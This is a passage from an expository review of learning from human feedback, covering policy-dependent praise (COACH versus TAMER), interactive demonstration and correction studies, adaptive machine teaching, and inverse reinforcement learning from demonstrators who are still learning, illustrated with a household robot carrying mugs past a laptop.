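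People who compared the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected often missed harmful updates. When the new policy was worse on average across 18 boards, they chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who saw the two policies on a board where the policies' scores differed most. Solomon and colleagues attribute the difference to a default belief that feedback helps. The belief has some basis, since 65% of the comparisons across all boards showed an improvement among participants who received every update automatically. But a trainer who holds it will keep responding to the robot's old policy after it has changed, and she will give no feedback on situations she never sees.

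### TAMER and the trouble with faint praise

TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted score, instead treats each score as a fixed measure of how good an action is in a given situation, regardless of the learner's current habits.

MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case where this goes wrong. They wanted the TurtleBot to stay still whenever a ball was present and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay, with many rapid rewards that added up to a large score, and then taught it to drive forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. After they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

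For example, suppose the program predicts 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward, and the trainer gives a single reward of 1 for staying, meaning "yes, still right". Because the reward is lower than the prediction, the program lowers the prediction, say halfway to the reward, which makes it 3. Driving forward now has the higher prediction, even though the trainer meant to approve of staying. Under COACH, any positive score for staying would have made staying more likely.

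A trainer who tapers her praise will produce this situation repeatedly. TAMER learns nothing when it gets no feedback, so if Ruth stopped scoring good deliveries altogether, its predictions would not change. The damage occurs while she still scores them but gives lower scores than before.

MacGlashan and colleagues used simulations to test how much it matters to guess the trainer's habits correctly. They compared COACH and TAMER with Q-learning, a standard method that treats every score as reward and tries to maximize the total over time. The learner had to get around a row of bad squares to reach a goal on an 8-by-5 grid. Each method ran 99 times with each of three artificial trainers.

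| Artificial trainer | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to the goal and the bad squares | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor without eligibility traces, reasonable with them |
| Gives each action a fixed score, whatever the learner's habits | Failed | Slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| Gives the advantage | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still bad after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

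Q-learning failed with fixed scores for the same reason that the dog in Ho and colleagues' study ended up with a positive total. Fixed praise for each good step lets a learner keep collecting reward by going in circles without ever finishing.

The third trainer gives exactly the feedback that COACH assumes, so COACH's win there is expected. In the last two rows, a designer who chose COACH loses a little if the trainer really gives fixed scores, while a designer who chose TAMER loses nearly a third of the runs if the trainer really gives the advantage. These results suggest that wrongly assuming feedback depends on the policy does less harm than overlooking that dependence, at least on a small grid with trainers who never tire or change their minds.

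### The case for each reading

The main argument for treating feedback as policy-dependent is that no single value for the detour can represent both 9.8 and −18.3. TAMER would learn a value between the two that describes neither group. The policy-dependent reading also lets trainers praise early progress and then stop giving feedback, as they tend to do anyway.

However, people often seem to judge against a fixed target. They scolded the alright dog for a detour that was normal for it, and they kept praising a dog that made no mistakes. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 34 of the 39 people sorted steps into right and wrong, or tiles into good and bad, without knowing anything about the dogs' habits. Fixed scores also have the practical advantage of staying valid. If Ruth's 4 on Monday means the same as her 4 on Saturday, the robot she scored and any other robot can learn from both scores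 repeatedly.

Some methods fall between these positions. They treat praise as a label, evidence that the action is part of the behaviour the trainer wants, and ignore its size. One of them, SABL, also estimates how often a given trainer praises or criticises, so it can learn something when she gives no feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues count these methods as policy-independent too, since the label for an action isn't supposed to change as the learner improves. A 2026 review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists reward, label and advantage as alternative interpretations of human feedback, and considers advantage the closer match when people judge actions relative to the learner's competence.

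People differ in how much their scores depend on the learner's recent performance, and the same person seems to give some scores that depend on it and some that don't. A learner therefore probably shouldn't assume that all scores depend on its performance or that none do. It could instead estimate the degree of dependence for each trainer. Ho and colleagues made a related suggestion in 2015, that models of teachers should include the teachers' inferences about what the learner already knows.

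### Old praise for a new policy

COACH used each piece of feedback once, as it came in. Neural networks need far more data than this provides, so programs that train them usually store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to do the same. The resulting program, Deep COACH, learned simple tasks in the video game Minecraft from raw images, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback.

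Deep COACH stores windows of experience, each ending when the trainer praised or criticised the agent, and replays them at random. Feedback is only −1, 0 or 1, so the trainer can still taper off her praise or switch to criticism, but she can only mark a bigger improvement by pressing more often. The agent always takes its most probable action, although the theory calls for sampling actions from the policy. Arumugam and colleagues accepted this mismatch because a trainer can't easily judge an agent whose behaviour keeps varying.

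Replay is a particular problem for policy-dependent feedback because the trainer gave each stored score in response to an earlier policy. Deep COACH partly corrects for this by multiplying each stored step by the action's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability when the learner took it. This adjusts for how often the learner would now take the action, but not for how the trainer would now judge it.

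In the earlier example, suppose a learner that mostly picks the worst action tries the middle one, at a probability of 10%, and gets +1. Later it picks the middle action in 30% of cases and the best one in nearly all the others. Its average is now well above 6, so a trainer who follows the advantage would criticise the middle action. Deep COACH instead multiplies the stored +1 by 3, the ratio of the new probability to the old. This correction can strengthen or weaken old praise but can never turn it into criticism, because a ratio of two probabilities is never negative.

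Methods that learn from corrections have the same problem. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes one such method, D-COACH, which is different from Deep COACH. When a person signals a direction, D-COACH shifts the robot's action slightly that way and trains the robot towards the result. Suppose the robot carries a mug 20 cm from the laptop and Ruth signals "further away", which sets a target of 25 cm. A week later, the robot passes at 30 cm. Replaying the old correction would now train it to move closer to the laptop, the opposite of what Ruth asked for. D-COACH therefore keeps only a small store of recent corrections.

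A variant called BD-COACH trains a model of the person to predict which way she would correct any action in any situation. When the robot revisits an old situation, it uses the model to predict her correction to the action it would take now, so the target is never out of date. A comparable model for praise would have to predict Ruth's score from both the delivery and the robot's current habits. Fitting it would require her scores for the same delivery at several stages of the robot's training. Ordinary training seldom provides those, because a robot that is learning well stops making the deliveries she scored in the first week.

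## Demonstrations and corrections that respond to the learner

Like her scores, Ruth's demonstrations can depend on what the robot does. If she sees it swing a mug over the corner of the laptop, she will probably use her next demonstration to show it how to avoid that corner. The robot then gets help where it needs it most, but its sample of her behaviour is skewed towards situations where it made mistakes.

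### Batch and interactive teaching

Zang, Tian and colleagues, in *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration* (2010), had 20 people teach a program to play a small version of Pac-Man. The maze was 7 by 8 squares, with nine dots and one ghost that always chased the player. The program learned from the games people played and then improved by playing on its own.

Ten people taught the program in batch, playing 30 games in a row without seeing what it had learned. The program then played 60 more by itself. The other ten taught interactively. They played 15 games, the program practised for another 30 out of sight, and then they watched it play the remaining 45. They could step in up to 15 times by pausing the game, rewinding it to a point before a mistake and playing on to the end themselves.

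By the end, the programs with interactive teachers played better, although those teachers gave about 24 demonstrations on average, compared with 30 in the batch group. The interactive teachers stepped in only after serious mistakes, and the program often played well enough before they had used all 15 of their chances.

The statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. Zang and colleagues report p-values of 0.023 to 0.037 for the last three games, but these match one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. With two-sided tests, only the last game would meet the usual 0.05 threshold. They also compared the groups after many games, which makes chance differences more likely. Unlike the other programs, the interactive ones also stopped trying random moves after game 45.

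Zang and colleagues also measured whether the interactive teachers changed what they showed. They calculated how often each teacher chose each move in each situation, first in the teacher's first 15 games and then in the later demonstrations. For each situation that appeared in both sets, they summed the squared differences between these frequencies, then averaged the sums across situations. For example, if someone went north half the time and east half the time in some situation, and later always went north, the difference for that situation would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

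The worse the program played after the first 15 games, the more its teacher changed. Early performance accounted for 83% of the variation in how much people changed (r-squared = 0.83). But this comes from only ten people, so by the usual approximation the true r-squared could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.96. The measure of change is also rough. A situation includes the positions of the ghost and every remaining dot, so probably few situations appeared in both lists, and someone who faced a situation only once or twice could seem to have changed by chance.

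A weak program may also have had a teacher who played badly at first and would have improved with practice regardless of the program. Practice alone can change demonstrations a lot. When 28 students guided a humanoid robot's arm through cleaning tasks in five sessions, their average success rose from 78.5% to 91.2%, even though the robot only replayed prepared movements and learned nothing. Comparing the batch teachers' first 15 games with their last 15 would show how much people's play changes when they can't see the program, but Zang and colleagues don't report this.

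There is better evidence that watching helped people understand the program better. By the end, everyone in the interactive group could estimate how well it played, while half of the batch group couldn't.

### Letting the teacher see what the learner has understood

In the Pac-Man study, people had to stop demonstrating to find out what the program had learned. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, gave teachers this information while they demonstrated. The teachers sorted objects into bins. When a teacher picked up an object, the robot predicted which bin she would choose and looked towards it, turning its head faster when it was more confident. It made the prediction by averaging the noisily rational model over all the sorting rules it still considered possible.

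They first tested the idea online, with 87 people and a virtual learner that moved to the bin it predicted. Objects lay in two rings around three bins. Those in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught the task twice, first without seeing the predictions and then with them.

Some people taught a learner that started out strongly favouring the nearest bin. Once they saw its predictions, they showed it more objects from the outer ring, and it sorted better. Others taught a learner that couldn't represent shape, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule. They also showed it more outer-ring objects, and more objects in total, but it sorted worse than when teachers couldn't see its predictions. It had to account for those placements in some other way, which probably damaged what it had learned about the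 inner ring. These teachers did get a more accurate idea of what their learner couldn't do.

Everyone saw the predictions on their second attempt, so practice may explain part of the change, but it can't easily explain why the two learners changed in opposite directions.

Huang and colleagues then had 17 students teach a PR2, a real robot that communicated its predictions only by turning its head. Almost nobody noticed the changes in speed, but nine students realised that its gaze had to do with the sorting rule. They showed it more objects from the outer ring, and it learned better. The other eight thought it was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding, and neither their teaching nor the robot's learning improved.

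### How novices choose examples

Even a teacher who knows what the learner has got wrong may not know which example would correct it. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), had 24 people teach a robot called Simon the concept "house", a pink triangle on top of a square. People showed Simon pairs of paper shapes and told it whether each pair was a house. Each pair had six properties, such as the colour of the top piece, and only three mattered. Five examples are enough if the teacher shows one house, then another with all three irrelevant properties changed, and then three near misses, each wrong in only one property that matters.

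Nearly everyone began with a house, but only two people changed all three irrelevant properties at once. About a third of the non-house examples were as informative as possible. Six of the 24 people taught the concept completely. In a follow-up, Cakmak and Thomaz asked ten people to use as few examples and questions as possible, and the mix of good and poor examples barely changed. Two of the ten taught the concept completely, compared with eight of 20 before anyone had received special instructions.

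People teach better with step-by-step guidance than without it. In Cakmak and Thomaz's *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (2014), people taught a virtual robot to recognise types of cartoon face. Without guidance, 17 of 80 people taught their concept completely, compared with 41 of 80 who received instructions based on the best strategy. Sixteen of the unguided teachers said they had tested the robot as part of their strategy, and a common approach was to give an example only when it answered "Not sure". This is sensible, but the examples then partly reflect what the robot had not yet learned.

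*Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), a preliminary study of 58 people teaching a simulated arm on a limited budget, found that people tended to give evaluative feedback earlier than demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues' learner, by contrast, started with demonstrations.

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, model how such teaching goes wrong. The teacher sees only a few of the robot's attempts, interprets them using her own assumptions, and chooses her next demonstration based on what she thinks the robot has learned. If the attempts she saw were unusually good, she will stop too early or leave out situations the robot still can't handle. In two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, evaluation and feedback based on this model made teaching about 169–180% more efficient than unguided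 teaching.

### When adapting to the learner saves examples

In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018), Chen, Singla and colleagues worked out when a perfect teacher gains by adapting. Their learner keeps track of every hypothesis that fits the examples so far and uses one of them as its current guess. A preference function σ(h′; h) assigns a number to each hypothesis h′ the learner could move to from its current guess h. After each example, the learner moves to a remaining hypothesis with the lowest number.

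Chen and colleagues compare how many examples two teachers need in the worst case when both know this function and the target. The adaptive teacher sees the learner's current guess before choosing each example, while the non-adaptive teacher knows only the learner's starting guess.

If the learner's preferences don't depend on its current guess, a teacher who adapts to the learner and one who doesn't need the same number of examples. Both must rule out every wrong hypothesis that the learner likes at least as much as the target. Those hypotheses stay the same whatever the learner guesses, so the teacher can plan all her examples in advance. Adapting can help only if the preferences both depend on the current guess, which makes them *local*, and include ties. Without ties, a teacher who knows the starting guess can work out every later guess without observing the learner.

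For example, suppose the robot wrongly treats a strip of seven squares on the table as out of bounds, and Ruth can mark one square at a time as allowed. After each mark, the robot keeps only the part of the strip on one side of that square out of bounds, and it may keep either side. If Ruth can see which part it kept, she needs three examples. She marks the middle square, then the middle of the remaining three, then the last one. If she can't see, she has to mark all seven, because the robot might always have kept the part containing a square she left out. For a strip of 15 squares, she would need 4 examples if she can see and 15 if she can't. If the robot always kept the left part, there would be no ties, and she could plan three examples in advance.

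Chen and colleagues prove a similar gap for a learner that has to find one or two rectangles on a grid. A non-adaptive teacher needs more examples than an adaptive one, by a factor that grows at least as fast as n / log n, where n is the number of squares in the learner's starting guess. They also ran an experiment with 200 people as learners and a program as the teacher. Adapting helped a lot when people started with two rectangles and the target was one, but a simple non-adaptive rule did nearly as well when the target was two.

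Both teachers in this theory know exactly how the learner updates, which no ordinary person does. Ruth can't work out the robot's next guess even if there are no ties, so watching it helps her even where the theorem shows no gain. Huang and colleagues similarly note that a teacher with a perfect model of the learner doesn't need feedback. The predictions improved learning mainly when the learner could learn the task but started with a bias its teacher didn't know about.

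### Doing a task and showing it

Teaching also changes how people carry out a task. Ruth is doing the task when she fetches her own tea, but showing it when she fetches tea so that the robot will learn how. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) built a Bayesian model of teaching by demonstration, and in two experiments people adjusted their demonstrations as the model predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a person is just doing the task, also learned better from showing than from doing. Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that a pause, repetition or exaggeration can carry extra meaning when the demonstrator and the learner both understand that the demonstrator means to convey something.

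A literal reading can go wrong when they don't share this understanding. The table gives made-up probabilities that someone simply doing the task would take each route past the laptop, depending on what she wants.

| What she wants | Over the laptop | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks clear of the laptop | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Speed | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Drinks at the edge of the table | 5% | 5% | 90% |

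Ruth wants drinks kept clear of the laptop. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to this wish and to a wish for speed. If she demonstrates a close pass, the probability it assigns to her real wish rises to 70/(70 + 25), or 74%. If she demonstrates a wide pass, it rises to 25/(25 + 5), or 83%. Exaggerating the clearance therefore helps the robot infer her wish, even though it interprets her demonstrations literally.

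But if the robot also considers the third possibility, then after a wide pass it gives Ruth's real wish a probability of only 25/(25 + 5 + 90), or 21%, and gives a wish for drinks at the edge 75%. This happens because Ruth exaggerated for emphasis and the robot interpreted the exaggeration as a preference.

The reverse mistake is to read an ordinary action as a lesson. Suppose Ruth fetches her own tea without thinking about the robot and takes the wide route, as she does one time in four. The robot is programmed to assume that she is teaching, and that a teacher has a 90% chance of picking the route that is clearest for what she wants and a 5% chance of picking each of the others. When the robot considers all three possibilities, the clearest route for keeping drinks clear of the laptop is the close pass, and the clearest for drinks at the edge is the wide one. The robot therefore gives her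 real wish a probability of 5/(5 + 5 + 90), or 5%, while a literal reading would give it 21%.

Either mistake can make Ruth's wishes seem to change when they haven't. She may exaggerate in week one and return to close passes once the robot seems to understand. A literal learner would conclude that she now likes mugs nearer the laptop. Recording whether each demonstration was a lesson or an ordinary errand would help avoid this. If the robot doesn't know which it was, it can give some weight to both readings.

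### Corrections, takeovers and silence

People correct what the learner did, so the learner's policy determines which corrections it can receive. The same is true of a *takeover*, in which the person takes control until the trouble is over. This selection is useful. In the Pac-Man study, rewinding put people in situations that the program had reached through its own mistakes. Ordinary demonstrations would probably have missed these situations, because a good player might never reach them.

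The selection does little harm if the learner only copies what Ruth does in each situation, and she acts the same way in that situation whether she is demonstrating or correcting. It causes bias if her corrections differ from her demonstrations, or if the learner averages over situations.

Suppose Ruth accepts any delivery that passes at least 20 cm from the laptop, but leaves 30 cm when she carries a mug herself. If the robot comes closer than 20 cm, she pushes it out to 20 cm and lets go. The robot pools her 20 demonstrations with her corrections and takes the average as the distance she likes.

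| Corrections added to the 20 demonstrations | Average distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 cm |
| 5 | 28 cm |
| 20 | 25 cm |
| 60 | 22.5 cm |

Ruth wants the same thing in every row. The more mistakes the robot makes, the closer to the laptop it aims, which leads to more mistakes. The robot would do better to treat each push as a comparison showing that she prefers 20 cm to, say, 12 cm. The comparison doesn't show whether she prefers 20 cm to 30 cm.

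Takeovers also make it harder to tell when a mistake began. The Pac-Man players showed roughly where they thought it began by choosing where to rewind to. Ruth can't rewind a robot in her kitchen, and she grabs its arm some time after it goes wrong, so the learner has to estimate which of its earlier movements she objected to. If it treats everything before she touched the arm as acceptable, it will learn to repeat the mistake.

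A robot can also learn from the times Ruth doesn't step in, if it has a model of when she does. Suppose her limit is either 10 cm or 20 cm, and she steps in on 90% of the deliveries that come closer than her limit and 5% of the others. The robot passes at 15 cm four times and she does nothing. The chance of this is 0.95⁴, or 81%, if her limit is 10 cm, and 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, if it is 20 cm. Her doing nothing is therefore about 8,000 times as likely with a 10 cm limit as with a 20 cm one.

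These odds depend heavily on whether she was watching. If she was out of the room for a random half of the deliveries, the odds fall to about 10 to 1. If there is a 50% chance that she was out for all four, they fall below 2 to 1. A sensor that detects whether she is in the room would help the robot more than many further deliveries without a correction.

Ruth's threshold for stepping in can also shift, just as her scores can depend on what the robot usually does. She may stop the robot at 20 cm while she doesn't trust it and let 15 cm pass once she does. She may also lose interest. Four of the ten interactive teachers in the Pac-Man study said they would stay interested until the program played satisfactorily, so they might not have corrected the small errors that remained after that. To find out whether Ruth approves or has merely stopped correcting it, the robot could ask her for demonstrations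 at random times. Because the timing wouldn't depend on its mistakes, it could compare these demonstrations fairly with the ones she gave in week one.

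## Demonstrators who are still learning the task or their own tastes

Ruth's demonstrations can change even if she ignores the robot, because she is learning too. In week one she doesn't know how easily a full mug tips when the arm speeds up, and she has never had to decide which side of the laptop she likes her tea on. By week four she knows both. Suppose a program, the *observer*, only watches her during this time and tries to infer what she wants. In a related problem, the "assistive bandit", the machine also acts on what it infers.

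### Why inverse reinforcement learning presumes an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, so it needs an assumption about how the two are related. It usually assumes that the demonstrator is an expert who makes occasional mistakes.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning from a Learner* that infinitely many rewards explain even an expert's behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every action is equally good. The noisily rational model rules out the zero reward, because under that model someone who cared about nothing would act at random.

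A novice's actions don't reliably show what she wants. If Ruth carries a mug over the laptop in week one because she doesn't know that the gripper slips, an observer that assumes she is an expert will conclude that she doesn't mind the risk. Giles and Chan give similar examples, such as a listener who can't know how much she enjoys a genre of music until she has tried it, and a labeller who only understands the instructions properly after working through some images.

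### Simulating the demonstrator's learning

Giles and Chan keep the Bayesian procedure, in which each demonstration shifts the odds between candidate rewards. But they replace the fixed expert with a simulated novice for each candidate:

1. The observer creates one simulated novice per candidate reward. They all start out identical, valuing every action at 0.
2. It watches the real person make one attempt at the task, and works out how likely each simulated novice was to act that way. Candidates whose novice was likelier to do so gain probability.
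3. For each candidate, it fills in the rewards that the attempt would have brought if that candidate were true, and updates the simulated novice as if it had received them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next attempt.

The same experience is pleasant under one candidate and unpleasant under another, so the simulated novices come to behave differently. The candidate whose novice changed as the real person did ends up with the most probability. In Giles and Chan's experiments, each novice keeps a running average of how well each action has turned out and applies the noisily rational rule to those averages instead of the true Q values.

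### Apples and bananas

In the smallest example, a person chooses between two actions. Action A normally yields an apple and action B a banana, but with probability ε the fruit is switched. The observer sees each choice and the resulting fruit, and has two rounds to find out whether the person prefers apples or bananas.

As an invented example, suppose the fruit she prefers is worth +1 to her and the other −1, β is 2, and after trying an action once, she values it at the worth of the fruit it gave her. Her first choice is no evidence of her preference, since she values both actions at 0 and picks at random. Say she picks A and gets an apple. If she prefers apples, she now values A at 1 and B still at 0, so she picks A again with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If she prefers bananas, she values A at −1 and picks it again with probability 12%. Seeing her pick A again multiplies the odds that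 she prefers apples by about 7.4. This calculation doesn't involve ε, because she reacts to the fruit she got, however it came about.

By contrast, an expert who knows ε and prefers apples expects A to be worth 1 − 2ε on average and B to be worth 2ε − 1. The more often the fruit is switched, the less her choice matters and the closer she comes to choosing at random. The table gives the average probability the observer assigns to the person's true preference after two rounds, starting from 50%.

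| Chance that the fruit is switched (ε) | Watching an expert | Watching a novice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 79% |
| 25% | 87% | 79% |
| 40% | 63% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 79% |

Giles and Chan calculated the information in the two rounds exactly and found the same pattern. At ε = 0.5, A and B are equally likely to produce an apple, so the expert's choices can't show which fruit she prefers. The novice's choices still can, because she tends to repeat an action that just gave her the fruit she likes and drop one that didn't.

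At ε = 0.5, the novice's last fruit doesn't predict the next, so she is mistaken to react to it, but her reaction reveals her preference. If she knew the fruit was random, she would have no reason to react, and an observer that still modelled her as a novice would infer a preference from chance. The observer also has to see the fruit. It would learn nothing from the choices alone at ε = 0.5, because people with either preference would repeat their first action half the time.

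An expert's behavior can fail to reveal her reward even when her actions matter. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four candidate rewards, which differed only in raising or lowering the value of every action in a state by the same amount. An expert compares the actions with each other, so this amount cancels out, and the observer learned nothing about the true reward from watching her. A novice who has tried only one action compares it with others that she still values at 0, so the amount affects whether she tries it again. After 500 attempts by a novice with β = 5, the observer was practically certain of the true reward.

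### What the wrong model costs

The main test used a 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two reward squares, on which demonstrators sometimes slipped sideways. Each reward square could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. That makes 25 possible pairs of values, so the observer initially gave the true pair a probability of 4%.

When the observer had the right model of the demonstrator, novices were more informative than experts at β = 2 and less informative at β = 10. In other randomly generated environments, a single attempt by a novice revealed less than one by an expert, but a long series of attempts revealed more. Giles and Chan explain that the expert's attempts all give the same kind of information, about the best way to act, while each change in the novice also shows how much she liked what had just happened.

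The observer learned almost nothing when it used the wrong model. Whether it treated novices as experts or experts as novices, it gave the true reward a probability of just over 4% after 181 attempts. Treating novices as experts probably failed because an uninformed person wandering around looks like an expert who places little value on either square.

The novice's earliest attempts most misled an observer that had no model of learning, and the observer's inferences improved as the novice came closer to expert behaviour. Giles and Chan see this as a justification for letting people practise before data collection begins, as Christiano and colleagues did with their raters. Practice keeps early attempts from misleading such an observer, but it also discards data that an observer with a good model of learning could have used.

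A roughly correct model of how the demonstrator learns recovered much of the accuracy lost by assuming she was an expert. Giles and Chan varied λ, a number that determines how a novice assigns credit to her actions. At λ = 0 she uses the immediate reward plus her own estimate of what will follow, and at λ = 1 she uses all the reward she actually received afterwards. When the demonstrator's λ was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. The worst guesses of λ did about as badly as assuming an expert.

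A probability of 20% is five times the starting value, but it can still leave most of the probability on wrong rewards. The observer also always had the right β and the right family of learning rules. The test therefore covers a wrong setting within that family, but gives little evidence about people who learn by some other rule, such as reasoning about the layout or copying a friend.

### Inferring the reward from improvements

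Simulating a novice for every candidate reward is easy with 25 candidates but impossible with a continuous range of them. Jacq and colleagues instead infer the reward from how the demonstrator's behaviour changes during learning. In their illustration, Alice learns a traditional Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather while her French friend Bob, who doesn't understand their conversation, watches. The question is whether Bob can work out the aim of the game from the moves Alice abandons and adopts, and end up playing better than both of them.

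Their method assumes that each new policy is better than the last by the demonstrator's own reward. It also assumes a particular kind of improvement. The demonstrator works out how well each action would turn out if she otherwise kept to her old policy π₁, then switches to a new policy π₂ that applies the noisily rational rule to those values. An observer that knows both policies, β and how the environment behaves can reverse this step:

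r(s, a) = (1/β) · (ln π₂(a | s) + γE[D(s′)])

The logarithm recovers the values she must have given the actions, up to a constant in each state. The second term removes the part of those values that came from later steps. D(s′) measures how much her policy changed in the next state. The result may differ from the true reward, but only in ways that don't change the best policy.

The second term disappears for the robot at the counter because the job ends after one choice. If Ruth's demonstrations settle at going round the laptop 67% of the time, leaving the mug 24% and going over 9%, the logarithms of these probabilities are one unit apart. With β = 1, these gaps match those between the Q values of 3, 2 and 1 that produced the percentages.

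Jacq and colleagues first tested this on a small grid. A demonstrator that moved at random scored −19.7, and after one improvement it scored 0.72. From those two policies, the observer recovered a reward, trained on it, and scored 5.68, the best possible score. In this test the observer knew both policies exactly, which nobody does in practice. In a second test, it had to estimate each policy from 1,000 observed moves. It still outscored three of four kinds of simulated demonstrator and scored slightly below the fourth, by less than the spread between runs.

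Jacq and colleagues also ran experiments on simulated bodies with moving joints. On a scale where the demonstrator's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored between 1.4 and 1.54 on three bodies. On a one-legged hopper it scored −0.99, far worse than the demonstrator's first observed policy. The researchers suspect that the hopper fell so often in early training that the observer concluded lying on the ground was rewarding. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the observer made the same kind of error as someone who concludes from Ruth's early spills that she likes a wet table.

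### When improvement isn't steady

Jacq and colleagues assume that the demonstrator keeps improving, but Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people also make mistakes as they learn. Ramponi and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator adjusts her behaviour in the direction her reward currently favours. A step in that direction can overshoot and make her performance worse, but the observer can still learn from it.

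Their method describes the reward as a weighted sum of known features and searches for the weights that best predict the demonstrator's changes. Suppose Ruth's habits consist of how wide she swings the mug and how fast she moves. Each unit of weight on clearance would push her width up by 2 and her speed down by 1, and each unit on speed would push her width down by 1 and her speed up by 2. If her width goes up by 3 and her speed stays the same, the only weights that fit are 2 for clearance and 1 for speed.

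In practice, an observer sees the demonstrator's behaviour but not the numbers that define her policy, so the method first estimates her policy at each stage by copying her behaviour. It then alternates between estimating the size of her learning steps and the reward weights. In a grid test with four kinds of demonstrator, it recovered the reward even for those that didn't learn in the assumed way. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one kind and needed more observations for two others. Ramponi and colleagues' method also succeeded on the hopper, but the comparison there wasn't quite even. Their method was given a short list of relevant features, such as how far the hopper had moved, while Jacq and colleagues' method had to learn its reward with a neural network.

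Both teams skipped the first part of the demonstrators' training in most of the tests with simulated bodies. Ramponi and colleagues call those steps too noisy. That is in tension with the hope that early mistakes are especially informative, and a person's first attempts will probably be noisier still. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) makes the stronger assumption that the observer already knows the size of the demonstrator's learning steps, which nobody knows for Ruth.

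### What watching cannot settle

An observer cannot learn some things about a demonstrator, however long it watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what a recommender could infer about someone who is still finding out which films she likes, under two different assumptions about her.

The weaker assumption is that her choices become nearly as good, on average, as always picking the best option. An observer can then find her favourite by predicting that she will repeat her last choice, but it can't learn how she ranks the other options. Someone who only ever watches thrillers may love them and dislike other films, or she may like all films equally. Her choices would be the same either way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can overcome this limit.

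Under the stronger assumption, she chooses noisily and her estimates of her own tastes converge on the truth, so an observer can recover her tastes by counting her choices. For example, a viewer with β = 1 might value three genres at +1, 0 and −1, and pick her first 20 films at random before choosing noisily by her true tastes. The observer takes the logarithm of each genre's share and subtracts the average. This would typically give estimates of about +0.76, −0.06 and −0.70 after 100 films, and +0.97, −0.01 and −0.96 after 1,000. The early random choices stay in the record but become a smaller part of it. The method requires knowing β, and it gives no estimates until she has tried every genre at least once.

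Few people give the same kind of signal a thousand times, so diluting early mistakes with later signals will often be too slow. All of these methods also assume that she had her tastes from the start and only had to discover them. If watching thrillers made her like them, the observer is looking for a fixed reward that didn't exist when she made her first choices.

### The missing human tests

The main objection to this work is that its demonstrators are artificial. Giles and Chan, Jacq and colleagues, and Ramponi and colleagues all used simulated demonstrators, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues give proofs but no experiments. Giles and Chan explain that the true reward and learning rule of real people are unknown, so the inference can't be checked against them. The paper lists human experiments as future work.

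To test the learning models on real learning, an experimenter could teach people an unfamiliar game, pay them by a scoring rule that the observer doesn't know, and check whether the observer recovers the rule from their progress. This assumes that people mostly want the money. The test wouldn't work for tastes, where the best available check may be what the same people choose once their tastes have settled.

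Without such tests, the closest evidence on how people change comes from studies of *motor adaptation*, in which people gradually adjust their movements to new conditions. New users of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps a person move, often resist it at first by tensing opposing muscles at the same time, and only later let it do some of the work.

Adapting may take much longer than a typical practice session. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) gives about 330 minutes for people and exoskeletons to settle. The figure comes from *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance* (Poggensee and Collins, 2021), in which newcomers learned to walk with powered ankle exoskeletons. Poggensee's thesis, *Understanding the human contribution to the human-exoskeleton system*, concludes that training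 should last much longer than it traditionally does, and that moderate variation in the assistance speeds up adaptation while too much hinders it.

Other figures are much lower. The trade publication Exoskeleton Report put the average familiarisation time in the same study at about two hours. Users of a wearable robot called the Myosuit seemed to get its full benefit within ten minutes, according to *Learning to walk with a wearable robot in 880 simple steps*, a pilot study. In *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit*, eight people wearing a device that assists the hip seemed fully adapted by the third session. The devices and procedures differ, so there is no single waiting time after which an observer can safely assume a person has adapted. *Short-Term Adaptations to Lifting and Gait Kinematics* notes that the field has no standard familiarisation period, which makes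 results hard to compare.

Two findings bear on the inference methods. Exoskeleton Report mentions that some users in the 2021 study got worse with time, which is evidence from real people against the assumption of steady improvement and supports Ramponi and colleagues' objection. In *Neuromechanics and Energetics of Walking With an Ankle Exoskeleton*, participants were still tensing opposing muscles after 25 minutes, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the participants needed more time or whether nobody could learn to walk with that controller. An observer would face the same ambiguity in judging whether a user's poor performance was temporary.

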